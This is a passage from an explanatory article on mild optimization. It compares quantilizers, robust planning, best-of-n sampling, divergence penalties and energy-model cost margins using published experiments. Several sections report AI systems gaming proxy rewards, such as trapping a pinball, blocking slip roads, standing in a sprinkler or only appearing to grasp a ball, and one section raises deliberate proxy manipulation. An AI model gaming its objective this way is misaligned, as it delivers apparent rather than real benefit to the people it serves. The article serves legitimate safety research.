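| Harm and benefits without limit | Imitation |

Even when the missing term can only reduce an action's value, quantilizing has no advantage if the possible harm is small enough. With normal scores and k at 0.01, the best quantilizer guarantees 1.94, while the best of a million actions scores 4.86. If no action can do more than 2.92 of hidden harm, the full optimizer's guarantee is at least as good as the quantilizer's.

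Choosing which row applies requires a judgement about the task. In the pinball game, one of Carey's three test tasks, the missing term is a penalty for trapping the ball, so it can only lower the score. The other two tasks have no such limit, and a system that acts in the wider world would usually resemble them. But no robust planner would work with an unlimited uncertainty set. If a crate could weigh anything, the haulier could guarantee only an empty lorry. Both methods need a limit on what may be wrong, and they differ mainly in the evidence available for setting it.

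### Evidence for the limit

A robust planner can often calculate the limit from records. *Robust Optimization of Rank-Dependent Models with Uncertain Probabilities* (2025) sets the size of an uncertainty set with a standard statistical formula. If the planner measures distance by relative entropy, the largest distance allowed is

χ² / 2n

where n is the number of records and χ² comes from a table. For two possible outcomes and 95% confidence, it is 3.84.

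Suppose half of the haulier's past months were bad. With 50 months of records, the set includes shares of bad months up to about 64%. The steady contract is better when more than 58% of months are bad, so a robust haulier takes it. With 200 months, the set reaches only 57%, so the haulier takes the contract with the higher average and the premium falls to zero.

No such formula exists for k, because the records omit the hidden cost. *Embedded Agency* raises the open question of how to estimate a quantilizer's expected error or choose the acceptable level of risk. The random-choice agent in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* has a similar difficulty, because its threshold depends on the fraction of false rewards, which it cannot observe.

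Inspectors can help by auditing a sample of base actions against everything that matters, including whatever the proxy leaves out. If they find no harm in 300 actions, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of base actions are harmful. But a quantilizer with q = 0.026 could take harmful actions 38 times as often, or up to 38% of the time. To be equally confident that the quantilizer's rate is below 1%, the inspectors would need to find no harm in about 11,400 base actions.

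Those figures bound how often harm occurs, but k also depends on how severe it is. An action that the base distribution takes once in a million, and that does a million units of hidden harm, adds 1 to k. That is 100 times the value of k in the normal example, and an audit of 10,000 actions would miss the action 99% of the time. This problem doesn't arise with a weight error of at most 10%, because a single crate can add only a known amount to the load. Inspectors may also fail to recognize a harm they see, particularly if the designers left it out of the objective because nobody had thought of it.

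### Harm at the top of the ranking

A budget of uncertainty makes robust plans cheaper when independent errors partly cancel. Hidden costs as defined here are never negative, so they cannot cancel each other. A solvent that costs the haulier an average of £80 a trip will cost about £8,000 over 100 trips.

Hidden costs may also be concentrated among the actions that score highest on the proxy. If they were unrelated to the proxy score, a quantilizer and a full optimizer would both have the same expected hidden cost as the base distribution, and quantilization would be pointless. The 1/q factor applies in full when all the harm lies in the top fraction q, and Goodhart's law is a reason to expect something close to that. The worst case, which is very unlikely for a knapsack of 200 items, may be normal for a quantilizer, so k/q can be a realistic forecast of the loss.

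A designer who believes the harm is concentrated at the very top of the ranking could leave those actions out. With normal scores, drawing from between the 85th and 95th percentiles gives an average proxy score of 1.30, compared with 1.75 for the 0.1-quantilizer, which draws from the top tenth. If all the harm lies in the top 5%, this rule avoids it and does better than the 0.1-quantilizer whenever k is above about 0.045. The rule is not optimal under the maximin theorem, because an adversary who knew it would move the harm to the actions it selects. With k at 0.01, it would guarantee only 1.20, compared with 1.65 for the 0.1-quantilizer. A solvent doesn't move in response to the haulier's rule, so the theorem's worst case may be too pessimistic here, but relying on that requires knowing roughly where the harm is.

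## Measured effects of weaker optimization in AI systems

To test whether mild optimization makes up for its cost, researchers give each task two scores. The system optimizes one, the proxy, and the researchers withhold the other, the true score. The realized cost of a mild method is the full optimizer's true score minus the mild method's. This cost is negative in most of these experiments, meaning the mild method scores higher, but simply imitating the base distribution often does nearly as well.

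### Quantilizers in three simulated tasks

Carey altered three standard test environments so that the written reward no longer matched the aim.

| Task | Proxy | True score | What the full optimizer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car (drive out of a valley) | How far right the car is | Higher for reaching the finish sooner | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
| Hopper (move a simulated leg) | Average forward lean | Duration of the run plus distance travelled | Leaned forward and fell over |
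| Video Pinball | Game score | Game score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

People supplied the base distribution by playing the 380 pinball games, 901 runs of Mountain Car and 3,835 runs of Hopper. For each task, Carey trained a neural network to imitate all the runs. The quantilizers were similar networks that imitated only the top half, quarter, tenth or hundredth of those runs, ranked by the proxy. The full optimizers learned from the proxy by trial and error.

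The quantilizers earned a higher true score than the full optimizer in all three tasks, so weaker optimization improved performance. However, only the Hopper quantilizer with q = 0.01 clearly beat the imitator. In Mountain Car and pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator, so ignoring the proxy would have worked better in those two tasks.

Hopper was probably the exception because runs with more forward lean also tended to cover more distance. The top 1% of runs by lean, about 38 runs, therefore also had above-average true scores.

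These results don't match the theory well. Carey's guarantee for quantilizers covers only pinball, yet quantilization worked best in Hopper. The guarantee concerns the worst case, so it doesn't imply that quantilization will beat imitation in any particular task. Carey also points out that the networks learned from a sample of human play and only approximated the runs they were given. In pinball, the proxy score showed no clear trend as q decreased. An exact quantilizer's proxy score cannot fall when q decreases, so the pinball networks were probably poor approximations.

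The size of the benefit in pinball also depends on the weight of the penalty for trapping the ball, which Carey was free to choose. With a weight of zero, the proxy would be accurate and the full optimizer would have the advantage. The experiments therefore show the direction of the effect but do not provide a percentage that would apply to other tasks.

### Best-of-n sampling and penalties

Developers of language models rarely use quantilizers, but they use two related methods. Both rely on a *reward model*, which is trained to predict which of two responses a person would prefer. The score it gives each response serves as the proxy.

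In *best-of-n sampling*, a language model writes n responses to the same prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest score. A response can be returned only if it is among the n drawn, so best-of-n makes no response more than n times as likely as before. The quantilizer's limit on expected hidden cost therefore applies here too, with q = 1/n. The two methods still choose differently, as this comparison for normally distributed proxy scores shows:

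| | Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | Best of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest factor by which a response becomes more likely | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of choosing from the top tenth | 100% | 65% |
| Average proxy score | 1.75 | 1.54 |
| Relative entropy from the base distribution | 2.30 | 1.40 |

The quantilizer has a higher average than best-of-n for the same limit on probabilities, but best-of-n has a higher average for the same relative entropy (KL divergence). A quantilizer with a relative entropy of 1.40 would need q = 0.25 and would average only 1.28.

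The other method changes the language model, usually by training it with the relative-entropy penalty that Brekelmans and colleagues analysed. The reference policy is then a *reference model*, usually the same language model before this training. Unlike a quantilizer, this method has no fixed limit on how much more likely a single response can become, and it doesn't require anyone to establish that the reference model is acceptably safe.

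### Where the true score peaks

Measuring how these methods affect real human preferences would take a very large number of human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses by marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred, and trained smaller proxy reward models on these labels. Then they optimized a language model against each proxy and recorded the gold score as the true score.

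The true score first rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the relative entropy from the reference model, the fitted curves are

best-of-n: true score = d(a − bd)

reinforcement learning: true score = d(a − b log d)

where a and b are constants for each proxy and method, and the reference model scores 0. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

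The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/2b and returns to zero at twice that distance. For best-of-n, the relative entropy is log n − (n − 1)/n, so we can convert distances into numbers of samples. Suppose the true score peaks at n = 100:

| n | Share of the peak gain |
|---|---|
| 2 | 41% |
| 10 | 86% |
| 100 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 92% |
| 10,000 | 74% |
| 5 million | Less than 1% |

Stopping at 10 samples loses 14% of the attainable gain, and continuing to 1,000 loses 8%. Near the peak, stopping too early or too late loses fairly little of the gain. The last row is an extrapolation far beyond the range Gao and colleagues tested.

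With reinforcement learning, the true score peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). This method needed far more relative entropy than best-of-n to either improve or damage the true score, so the same relative entropy does not mean that both methods are equally mild. With both methods, larger proxy models had a smaller b, which delayed the decline. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

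Gao and colleagues found that a penalty on relative entropy did not improve the true score that a model reached at a given distance from the reference model. The penalty only made the model stop moving away from the reference model sooner, as ending training early would. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Gao and colleagues think the true score declines mostly because optimization leads to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on, such as very long ones. The ordinary optimizer's curse does not explain the decline, because if the proxy were the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, the true score would keep rising with the proxy, only more slowly.

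The reinforcement learning curve also fits methods without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements of which response was better as the true score. The curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic function of relative entropy.

### How far to optimize

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the amount of preference data affects the curves. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) returned to this question in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, drew up to 8,192 responses to each prompt, and recorded each proxy's highest average true score.

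In their theoretical model, the gain over the reference model is at most

σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

where σ is the standard deviation of the true score, K is the relative entropy allowed, M is the number of comparisons and p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 1, this ceiling is 3.8 standard deviations for 600 comparisons and 5.2 for 300,000. Using 500 times as much data therefore raises it by only 37%. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow in line with log(pM). For best-of-n, this means that n should grow no faster than the number of comparisons.

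The measured peaks rose roughly with the square root of log M, as predicted. For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation and plain log M explained 99.0%, so the results hardly distinguish the two. They rule out growth in proportion to M, which explained only 57%. The pattern persisted when random noise reversed about a third of the labels. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the pattern with human preferences or with a model trained by reinforcement learning.

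Raising n in best-of-n sampling makes it more likely that a good response is among those drawn, but it also increases the damage from errors in the proxy. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that this damage can lower the true reward by up to about √n × ε, where ε is the proxy's typical error on the reference model's responses. The √n arises because best-of-n makes any response at most n times as likely as it is under the reference model, so the average squared error can grow at most n-fold and its square root at most √n-fold. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.01, √n × ε is 0.1 at n = 100 and 1, the whole range, at n = 10,000.

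Huang and colleagues propose an alternative called *inference-time pessimism*, which multiplies each response's probability by

the larger of 0 and (proxy score − cutoff)/β

where a larger β means more caution. Like a quantilizer, this rule ignores everything below a cutoff and limits how much more likely any response can become. Above the cutoff, however, it favours higher scores instead of raising every probability by the same factor. It is the exact solution to optimization with a chi-squared penalty.

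For a fixed β, the pessimistic method's guarantee does not weaken as the number of samples, n, grows. With the best settings, and ignoring constants, its loss is proportional to ε, compared with ε^(2/3) for best-of-n. At ε = 0.01, the losses are 0.01 and 0.046 respectively. In a test on school mathematics problems, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n increased, while the pessimistic method did not show this decline.

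*Soft best-of-n* is another way to weaken the selection. It draws n responses and chooses one at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(λ × proxy score). When λ is near zero, all n are about equally likely, and when λ is very large, the method becomes ordinary best-of-n. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a hedge against errors in the proxy. The paper also proves that as n increases in ordinary best-of-n, the average true score changes direction at most once.

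A single turning point in the true score makes the best n easy to find for anyone who can measure that score. Khalaf and colleagues provide an algorithm for finding it, but the algorithm needs a set of responses with both proxy and true scores. The turning point can also be a minimum, where the true score falls before it rises. A designer who sees a decline at n = 2 cannot tell from that result alone whether to stop or to try a much larger n.

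### Penalties for correlated proxies

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, tested penalties in four realistic tasks and one simple grid game. They call a reward a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward under a base policy. In all five tasks this correlation broke down when they optimized the proxy without a penalty:

- In traffic control, the proxy was average speed and the true reward was based on commuting time. The optimized cars blocked the slip roads so that motorway traffic could move freely.
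- In pandemic control, the proxy omitted the political cost of some decisions.
- In glucose monitoring, the proxy gave priority to saving money on insulin over the patient's health.
- In the language model task, a small reward model was the proxy and a larger one supplied the true reward.
- In the grid game, a robot that should water tomatoes earned proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato appeared to be watered.

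The usual penalty compares the optimized policy with the base policy one decision at a time, so it can miss harm that builds up. For example, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each decision looks similar to the base policy, but the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues instead used a chi-squared penalty that compares how often each policy reaches a given situation and takes a given action there. For a chatbot that answers one prompt at a time, both comparisons give the same result. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, with traffic and glucose in thousands.

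| Task | Proxy, no penalty | Base policy | Usual penalty | Chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −57.38 | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −29.57 | −12.26 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Glucose | −599.0 | −72.6 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 9.16 | 16.37 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Grid game | 2.35 | 5.86 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Both penalties had a negative realized cost in every task. In glucose monitoring, the chi-squared penalty's realized cost was −551 thousand, but the base policy, which does not optimize the proxy at all, already achieved 95% of that improvement. The base policy's share was between 93% and 98% in the other realistic tasks and about half in the grid game. As in Carey's experiments, most of the benefit came from not optimizing a bad proxy hard, and a smaller part from using the proxy a little.

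The chi-squared penalty clearly outperforms the usual one in glucose monitoring and the grid game. In the language model task the difference is 0.13, which is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.27 across training runs with the usual penalty.

These figures are also optimistic, because Laidlaw and colleagues report each penalty at the strength that gave the best true reward. Their theory recommends a strength, but it depends on the correlation between the proxy and the true reward, which a designer would have to estimate. The peaks that Aouad and colleagues report are optimistic too, because they chose n by looking at the true score.

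### Runs with an accurate proxy

Laidlaw and colleagues also trained policies directly on the true reward, without a penalty. These runs indicate how much a designer could gain from a correct objective, and how much of that gain a penalized proxy captures:

| Task | Base policy | Trained on the true reward | Share of the gain, usual penalty | Share of the gain, chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
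| Traffic | −2.28 | −0.93 | 70% | 84% |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −2.65 | 1% | 11% |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −43.4 | −3% | 86% |
| Grid game | 5.86 | 8.54 | 18% | 124% |

The chi-squared penalty's worst result is the pandemic one, where it left 89% of the possible gain unrealized. We cannot tell how much of that loss came from the penalty and how much from the proxy, because no run combined a penalty with the true reward. Such a run would have measured how much the penalty reduces the gain when the reward is correct.

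In the grid game, training on the penalized proxy did better than training on the true reward, so training on the true reward cannot have found the best policy. Carey had a similar difficulty in Mountain Car, where one common learning method got stuck on a poor strategy even when given the true score. Staying close to good demonstrations may help a system avoid such strategies. If so, some mild methods could do as well as stronger optimization, or even better, when the proxy is accurate and the optimizer is imperfect.

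For best-of-n, we can calculate how much a smaller n loses without running an experiment. If the proxy equals the true score and scores are normally distributed, the best of 100 averages 2.51 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 1,000 averages 3.24, so a designer who stops at 100 out of caution loses 0.73 standard deviations. The loss may be somewhat smaller in practice. For the four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined closely, the gold scores were skewed towards low values, which usually means fewer exceptionally good responses than a normal distribution would have.

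### Heavy-tailed errors

A penalty on relative entropy can fail completely if the proxy occasionally makes enormous errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than exponentially, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the reference model. If the errors are light-tailed, relaxing the penalty can make the optimal policy arbitrarily useful.

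The Pareto distribution, in which a fraction 1/x² of responses score above x, shows how this happens. One response in 100 million scores above 10,000, and these responses average 20,000. Suppose a model learns to give one of these responses 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the reference model. Its average proxy score rises by about 200, but its relative entropy from the reference model is only 0.13. With normally distributed scores, the same change would raise the average by 0.06. If the huge scores are errors, the Pareto model's higher average does not benefit its users.

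Other limits are more sensitive to this change. The model has made some responses a million times as likely, which a quantilizer with q = 0.1 cannot do, and the chi-squared measure of the change is about 10,000. A limit on probabilities reduces the possible harm, but it does not make the proxy informative. If most of the top-ranked responses have large errors, a quantilizer with a small q will mostly choose ones with large errors.

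Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with light-tailed errors. The failure that heavy-tailed errors can cause therefore does not explain the declines in the other experiments. Kwa and colleagues still consider it a serious possibility for future reward models, because heavy-tailed distributions are common in the real world.

### What the true score leaves out

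In most of these experiments the true score comes from a model or a simulator, and it can be wrong too. Gao and colleagues print the best-of-n answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At n = 10 the answer was a sponge, which is correct and had a gold score of 0.48. From n = 100 to n = 1,000 it was a sentence about a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. At n = 30,000 it was a pothole, which had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the correct answer. Laidlaw and colleagues left the language model task out of their runs on the true reward because a policy could exploit that reward too, given enough optimization.

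Human judges would not remove the problem entirely. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that was trained on human feedback and learned only to appear to grasp a ball. Their study excludes errors of this kind. It also excludes strategies in which a system deliberately manipulates the proxy, because their models were not capable enough to do that, and they warn that their curves may not hold for systems that are. Anyone can check the answers to the school mathematics problems, but accuracy does not measure any harm that a response might do.

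The experimenters also knew what each proxy was missing. Laidlaw and colleagues could measure the political cost of a lockdown because the simulator's true reward included it. A harm that nobody had thought of would be missing from both the proxy and the true reward.

Such a cost could considerably change the best amount of optimization. Suppose the recorded true score follows the best-of-n curve d(a − bd) and peaks at n = 100, but an unrecorded harm of bd² grows alongside it. The real value is then d(a − 2bd), which peaks at about n = 6. At n = 100, the harm cancels the entire gain in recorded score.

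## Which measured costs can stand in for the cost of mild optimization

Few experiments have measured mild optimization directly, and almost none used an accurate objective. A designer estimating its cost in a new task therefore has to use a figure from other research. Operations researchers have published many figures for the cost of accepting less than the optimum, but most of those figures measure something other than caution about an incomplete goal.

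### Five tests

Five questions help to decide whether a published cost can be borrowed:

1. What could be wrong? If the weights are uncertain, caution means leaving spare capacity. If the objective may be incomplete, caution means staying close to what people already do. The two lead to different plans, so the cost of one need not resemble the cost of the other. In some studies nothing could be wrong, and the cost paid for something else, such as a shorter computation.
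2. Did a model or real outcomes supply the score? A nominal cost leaves out any benefit of caution, and a realized cost includes only the harms that someone recorded.
3. Does the error grow as the search gets harder? A crate's weight is wrong by at most 10% however many loads the program compares. The expected hidden cost can rise each time a designer lowers *q*, so a figure measured at one strength of optimization may not hold at another.
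4. Did data determine the degree of caution? If a researcher chose 5% because it is a round number, the resulting cost mostly reflects that choice. Gotoh and colleagues call it "open loop" when planners fix a confidence level without looking at the data or the objective, as with the overcautious 95% portfolios.
5. How many near-optimal options exist? Leaving the optimum costs little if many other options are almost as good and the system can find them. A quantilizer finds them only as often as its base distribution contains them.

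### One knapsack, two kinds of caution

A single knapsack problem, with 200 items and a capacity of 4,000, allows a direct comparison of the two methods. Each item has a random whole-number weight from 20 to 29 and a random whole-number value from 16 to 77. The results below are approximations based on averages over such draws, not solutions for a particular set of items.

The items weigh about 4,900 in total, so roughly 900 units of weight must be left out. The best plan leaves out the 35 or so items worth less than about 1.08 units of value per unit of weight. They account for about 760 of the total value of 9,300, so the optimum is about 8,540.

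For the robust plan, suppose each weight may be wrong by up to 10%, and set the budget of uncertainty Γ at 36.8, as in one of the 2004 runs. The protected constraint reserves capacity for the 36.8 largest possible errors in the load. These errors come from the heaviest items, are 2.7 to 2.9 units each, and total about 104. To free that capacity, the program drops a few more of its least valuable items, which are worth about 1.1 units of value per unit of weight. The robustness premium is about 115 units of value, or 1.4%.

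A quantilizer needs a base distribution. The simplest one for this problem comes from adding items in random order until nothing else fits. These loads hold about 163 items and are worth about 7,580 on average, with a standard deviation of about 100. The top 1% of a normal distribution averages 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, so a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 averages about 7,850. That is 8% below the optimum, a shortfall nearly six times the robustness premium.

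Lowering *q* hardly helps. At *q* = 0.001 the loss is still 7%, and matching the robust plan would take a *q* below 10⁻¹⁶. Well over a billion loads are within 1% of the optimum, because there are so many ways to swap items of similar value and weight. But there are around 10⁴⁰ possible loads, and a randomly packed one has less than one chance in 10¹⁸ of being that good.

#### A competent base distribution

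Human packing is a more plausible baseline to imitate than random packing. In *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, Murawski and Bossaerts (2016) gave 20 participants eight small knapsack problems, with two attempts at each and four minutes per attempt. The screen showed the total value and weight of the items chosen so far, and participants earned more the closer they came to the optimal value. On average, their loads reached 97.4% of the optimal value, while random full loads would have reached 85.3%.

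If packers did equally well on the 200 items, they would average about 8,320. With that average and a standard deviation of 1% of the optimum (assumed, not measured), a quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 would get about 8,470. It would lose 0.8%, which is less than the robust plan loses. Changing the base distribution would cut the loss from 8% to below 1%, even though *q* is ten times as large.

On the eight small problems, participants found the exact optimum in 37.4% of attempts, ranging from 74.4% on the easiest problem to 2.7% on the hardest. A quantilizer that imitated these attempts with *q* = 0.027 would therefore lose nothing on any of the eight. With *q* = 0.1, it would still lose nothing on any problem that participants solved in at least 10% of attempts.

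People might not do as well with 200 items. The small problems had 1,381 possible full loads on average, and success fell as the number of items rose. But participants tended to start with the items worth most for their weight, and going through all 200 items in that order, packing each one that fits, comes within about 0.3% of the optimum.

#### Protection against different errors

Two cases show what each plan protects against. In the first, the true weights differ from the estimates by random amounts within the 10% range. In the second, one of the most valuable items does 2,000 units of hidden harm, and competent packers, who know about the harm, leave the item out 98% of the time.

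| Plan | Nominal cost | Chance of an overweight load | Chance of packing the harmful item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, Γ = 36.8 | 1.4% | At most 0.57% | 100% |
| Quantilizer over random full loads, *q* = 0.01 | 8% | About 30% | Over 90% |
| Quantilizer over competent packers' loads, *q* = 0.1 | 0.8% | About 30% | At most 20% |

The bound of 0.57% carries over from the 2004 experiments because it depends only on the number of items and the budget. The quantilizers' loads are often overweight because a full load usually has less than 20 units of capacity to spare. (The table assumes that competent packers also fill the knapsack.)

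The quantilizer over random loads has the highest nominal cost and provides almost no protection against either error. Random packing includes any given item about 82% of the time, whether or not it is harmful, so it is not a safe base distribution. Its 8% loss is therefore not the cost of protection against hidden harm, and a designer would be wrong to quote it as the typical cost of quantilization.

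A designer can combine the two methods by quantilizing only over loads that leave 104 units of capacity free. Leaving this space lowers the value of random loads by about 200, compared with 115 for the optimizer's load. The optimizer makes room by dropping the items worth least for their weight, while random loads lose average items, worth about 1.9 per unit of weight. A robustness premium measured with a full optimizer can therefore understate how much value a milder system would lose for the same protection.

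### Energy plans within a cost margin

Energy planners have measured near-optimal options in more detail than anyone else. Their usual models find the cheapest set of power stations, storage and cables that meets demand. A method called *modelling to generate alternatives* then explores plans that cost slightly more. It first finds the lowest possible cost C, and then solves the problem again with a new objective and the extra constraint

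cost ≤ (1 + ε) × C

where ε is the cost margin. The new objective might be to build as little onshore wind as possible. Repeating this for each technology, in both directions, gives the range of choices available within the margin.

In the lorry example, accepting a fee up to 10% below the best allows two loads, A with B and A with C. Energy planners would call crate A a *must-have* because every near-optimal plan includes it, and crate A also contains the solvent. The first load without it, which carries B, C and D together, qualifies only at a margin of 25%.

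Neumann and Brown (2019), in *The Near-Optimal Feasible Space of a Renewable Power System Model*, applied the method to a European electricity system divided into 100 regions. The cheapest system without carbon emissions cost €246 billion a year. Small margins already allowed large changes:

| Cost margin | Extra cost per year | What becomes possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | €1.2 billion | About 200 GW more or less onshore wind, or 150 GW more or less offshore wind |
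| 1% | €2.5 billion | A third less solar power |
| 4% | €9.8 billion | No onshore wind |
| 7.5% | €18 billion | No offshore wind |
| 10% | €25 billion | No solar power |

Even with a 10% margin, every plan needed more than 500 GW of wind power, some hydrogen storage, and some new transmission capacity. If wind turbines did some harm that the model left out, no plan within the margin could avoid it.

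These results assume that the cost estimates are correct. *Broad Ranges of Investment Configurations for Renewable Power Systems* (Neumann and Brown, 2021) varied the costs of wind, solar and storage in more than 50,000 runs. The lowest total cost ranged from €160 billion to €220 billion a year, but with 90% certainty, any amount of solar power between 100 and 1,000 GW was still possible within 8% of the lowest cost. The result for onshore wind was less stable. In the 2019 model, a margin of 4% was enough to do without it, but in 2021 only a few plans without it were within 8%. The two models differ in their costs and level of detail, so the number of near-optimal options depends partly on the model.

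Varying the inputs does not replace a cost margin. *Trading off regional and overall energy system design flexibility*, a 2023 study of the transition to net zero, points out that each design found by varying the inputs is optimal for its own inputs and need not be near-optimal for the original ones. That study used a margin of 5%, and *Revealing design archetypes and flexibility in e-molecule import pathways* (2025) used 10%. Analysts chose these margins, so neither is a measured loss.

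#### A margin that holds in every scenario

One recent study combines a cost margin with robustness. Schricker, Schmitt and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Low-Regret Energy System Transition Pathways with Modeling to Generate Alternatives*, planned the energy supply of a German industrial site from 2025 to 2045 under seven scenarios for the prices of electricity, gas, hydrogen and carbon permits. They measured each plan by its *regret*:

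(cost of the plan in a scenario − lowest possible cost in that scenario) / lowest possible cost in that scenario

Regret compares a plan with what a planner who knew the future would have done, while the realized cost compares it with a plan that someone might actually have chosen.

Plans made for a single scenario had worst-case regrets of 6.1% to 30.9%. The plan for the scenario with the cheapest gas did worst. It kept large gas-fired capacity and had no connection to the hydrogen grid, so it could not adapt when carbon permits reached €700 a tonne. The plan that minimized worst-case regret could switch between gas and hydrogen, and its regret never exceeded 2.2%. It therefore cost at least 22% less than the gas plan in the expensive-carbon scenario and at most 2.2% more in the cheap-gas scenario.

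Schricker and colleagues then explored every plan whose regret stayed within a chosen margin in all seven scenarios. The ranges of possible capacities were about 30% as wide at a 2.5% margin as at a 10% margin, and about 60% as wide at 3.5%. Most of the added choice thus came from the first small increases in cost.

Some of that choice was illusory, however, because a plan with money to spare can include equipment that is hardly used. This was true of nearly all the on-site hydrogen production within the 2.5% margin. The choices also limited one another. Fixing one decision at that margin typically reduced the ranges of the others to 73% of their width. Counting near-optimal options one technology at a time makes a problem look more flexible than it is.

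#### Using the margin well

The energy studies found alternatives because someone had identified what the model left out. Planners know that many people object to onshore wind turbines, so they search the plans within the cost margin for the one with the fewest turbines. They can't search for a plan that avoids a harm nobody has thought of. A satisficer that accepts any plan within 4% of the lowest cost might choose the one without onshore wind, or one with far too much of it.

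The plans that people carry out may not be near-optimal. According to *G-ORACLE* (2026), a historical study by Trutnevyte found that a national electricity system had developed quite differently from its cost-optimal path. A quantilizer based on past investment decisions could therefore exceed the minimum cost by more than the 5% or 10% that analysts usually consider acceptable.

### Where solvers stop

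Engineers also accept less than the optimum when a computation takes too long. Many planning problems include whole-number decisions, such as whether to start a power station, and finding a provably optimal plan can take days. A solver therefore keeps track of two values, the best plan found so far and a limit that no plan can beat. It stops when the *gap* between them is small enough. For Energy Exemplar's *Performance MIP Relative Gap*, a setting in energy modelling software, the gap is

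|best limit − best plan| / |best plan|

and the default target is 0.01%.

Working targets are often looser:

- MISO, which operates a power grid in the central United States, stops its day-ahead scheduling program at a gap of 0.1% or after 20 minutes, according to slides published by FERC (2020), the US energy regulator. A small percentage of cases run out of time with large gaps.
- For scheduling power stations quickly, *High Dimensional Three-Periods Locally Ideal MIP Formulations for the UC Problem* (2020) describes 0.5% as a very popular tolerance.
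- A home energy controller in *Smart Home Energy Management System for Power System Resiliency* (2020) could not reach its solver's default of 0.01% in reasonable time, so its designers set the target at 1%. Even then the solver stalled 7.5% of the time, and the controller used the best plan it had after five minutes.

A gap is an upper limit on the loss. *Developing heuristic solution techniques for large-scale unit commitment models* (2025) explains that a target gap limits how far the accepted plan can be from the optimum. The plan may be optimal even if a gap remains, because the gap can come from a loose bound on the optimum. *Warm-Startable Progressive Integrality Outer-Inner Approximation for AC Unit Commitment with Conic Formulation* (2026) therefore reports the gap separately from the plan's true distance from the optimum. Energy Exemplar warns in its documentation that the gap is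 "not a measure of optimality".

How engineers formulate a problem can change the gap considerably. *Optimal offering strategy for an aggregator across multiple products* (2022) compared two formulations of a problem in which a company trades several products in the European day-ahead electricity market. One reached a gap of 1% in about 70 minutes, while the other was still approaching 4.5% after 24 hours. The difference could lie entirely in the limits, so the second plan's larger gap does not necessarily mean a larger loss.

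A solver with a target gap is literally a satisficer, because it accepts the first plan it can prove is good enough, but it is not a mild optimizer. It is designed to find high-scoring plans early, like the haulier's program that examined loads from the highest fee down and stopped at A and B. It stops early to save time, and a faster computer would bring it closer to the optimum. For the 200-item knapsack, a gap of 0.1% means a loss of at most 9 units, compared with 115 for the robust plan and about 690 for the quantilizer over random loads.

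Small gaps can still matter for things the objective omits. Two power schedules with almost the same total cost may start different power stations and so pay different owners. Accepting any schedule within the gap leaves such effects to chance. *The uplift payment elimination through the Lagrangian relaxation of the redundant constraints* (2022) cites Eldridge and colleagues, who calculate a limit on how much money suboptimal schedules can redistribute.

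### Verdicts on five kinds of measured cost

The following table applies the five tests to these two kinds of cost and to the three from earlier sections.

| Measured cost | What could be wrong | Source of the score | Does the error grow with search? | Did data set the caution? | Near-optimal options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal robustness premiums | Numbers in the model | The model | No, the uncertainty set limits it | Seldom | Many in some problems, few in others |
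| Out-of-sample results | Numbers in the model | New data | Somewhat, through the optimizer's curse | Sometimes | Many, if the reward is smooth |
| Over-optimization curves | The objective | A separate true score | Yes | Yes, but usually with the true score | Rarely counted |
| Cost margins | Usually nothing, sometimes prices | The model | No | No, analysts choose the margin | Many, and measured directly |
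| Solver gaps | Nothing | The model | No | No, time limits set it | Usually many, but not counted |

Only the over-optimization curves involve an incomplete or faulty objective whose error grows with more search. The other costs are evidence about the cost of mild optimization only where both depend on the same feature, such as a threshold.

| Measured cost | Informs | Reason | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
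| Nominal robustness premiums | Neither | A full optimizer chooses the robust plan, without a threshold or a base distribution | Too low if the base distribution is poor, and possibly too high if it is good |
| Out-of-sample results | Satisficing, in its robust form | Robust satisficing makes the same trade-off as distributionally robust optimization | Cost too low for large amounts of caution, and benefit too low because the records omit hidden harm |
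| Over-optimization curves | Both, if the satisficer draws its options at random | Best-of-*n* has the same limit on probabilities as a quantilizer with *q* = 1/*n* | Cost too low, because researchers chose proxies that fail |
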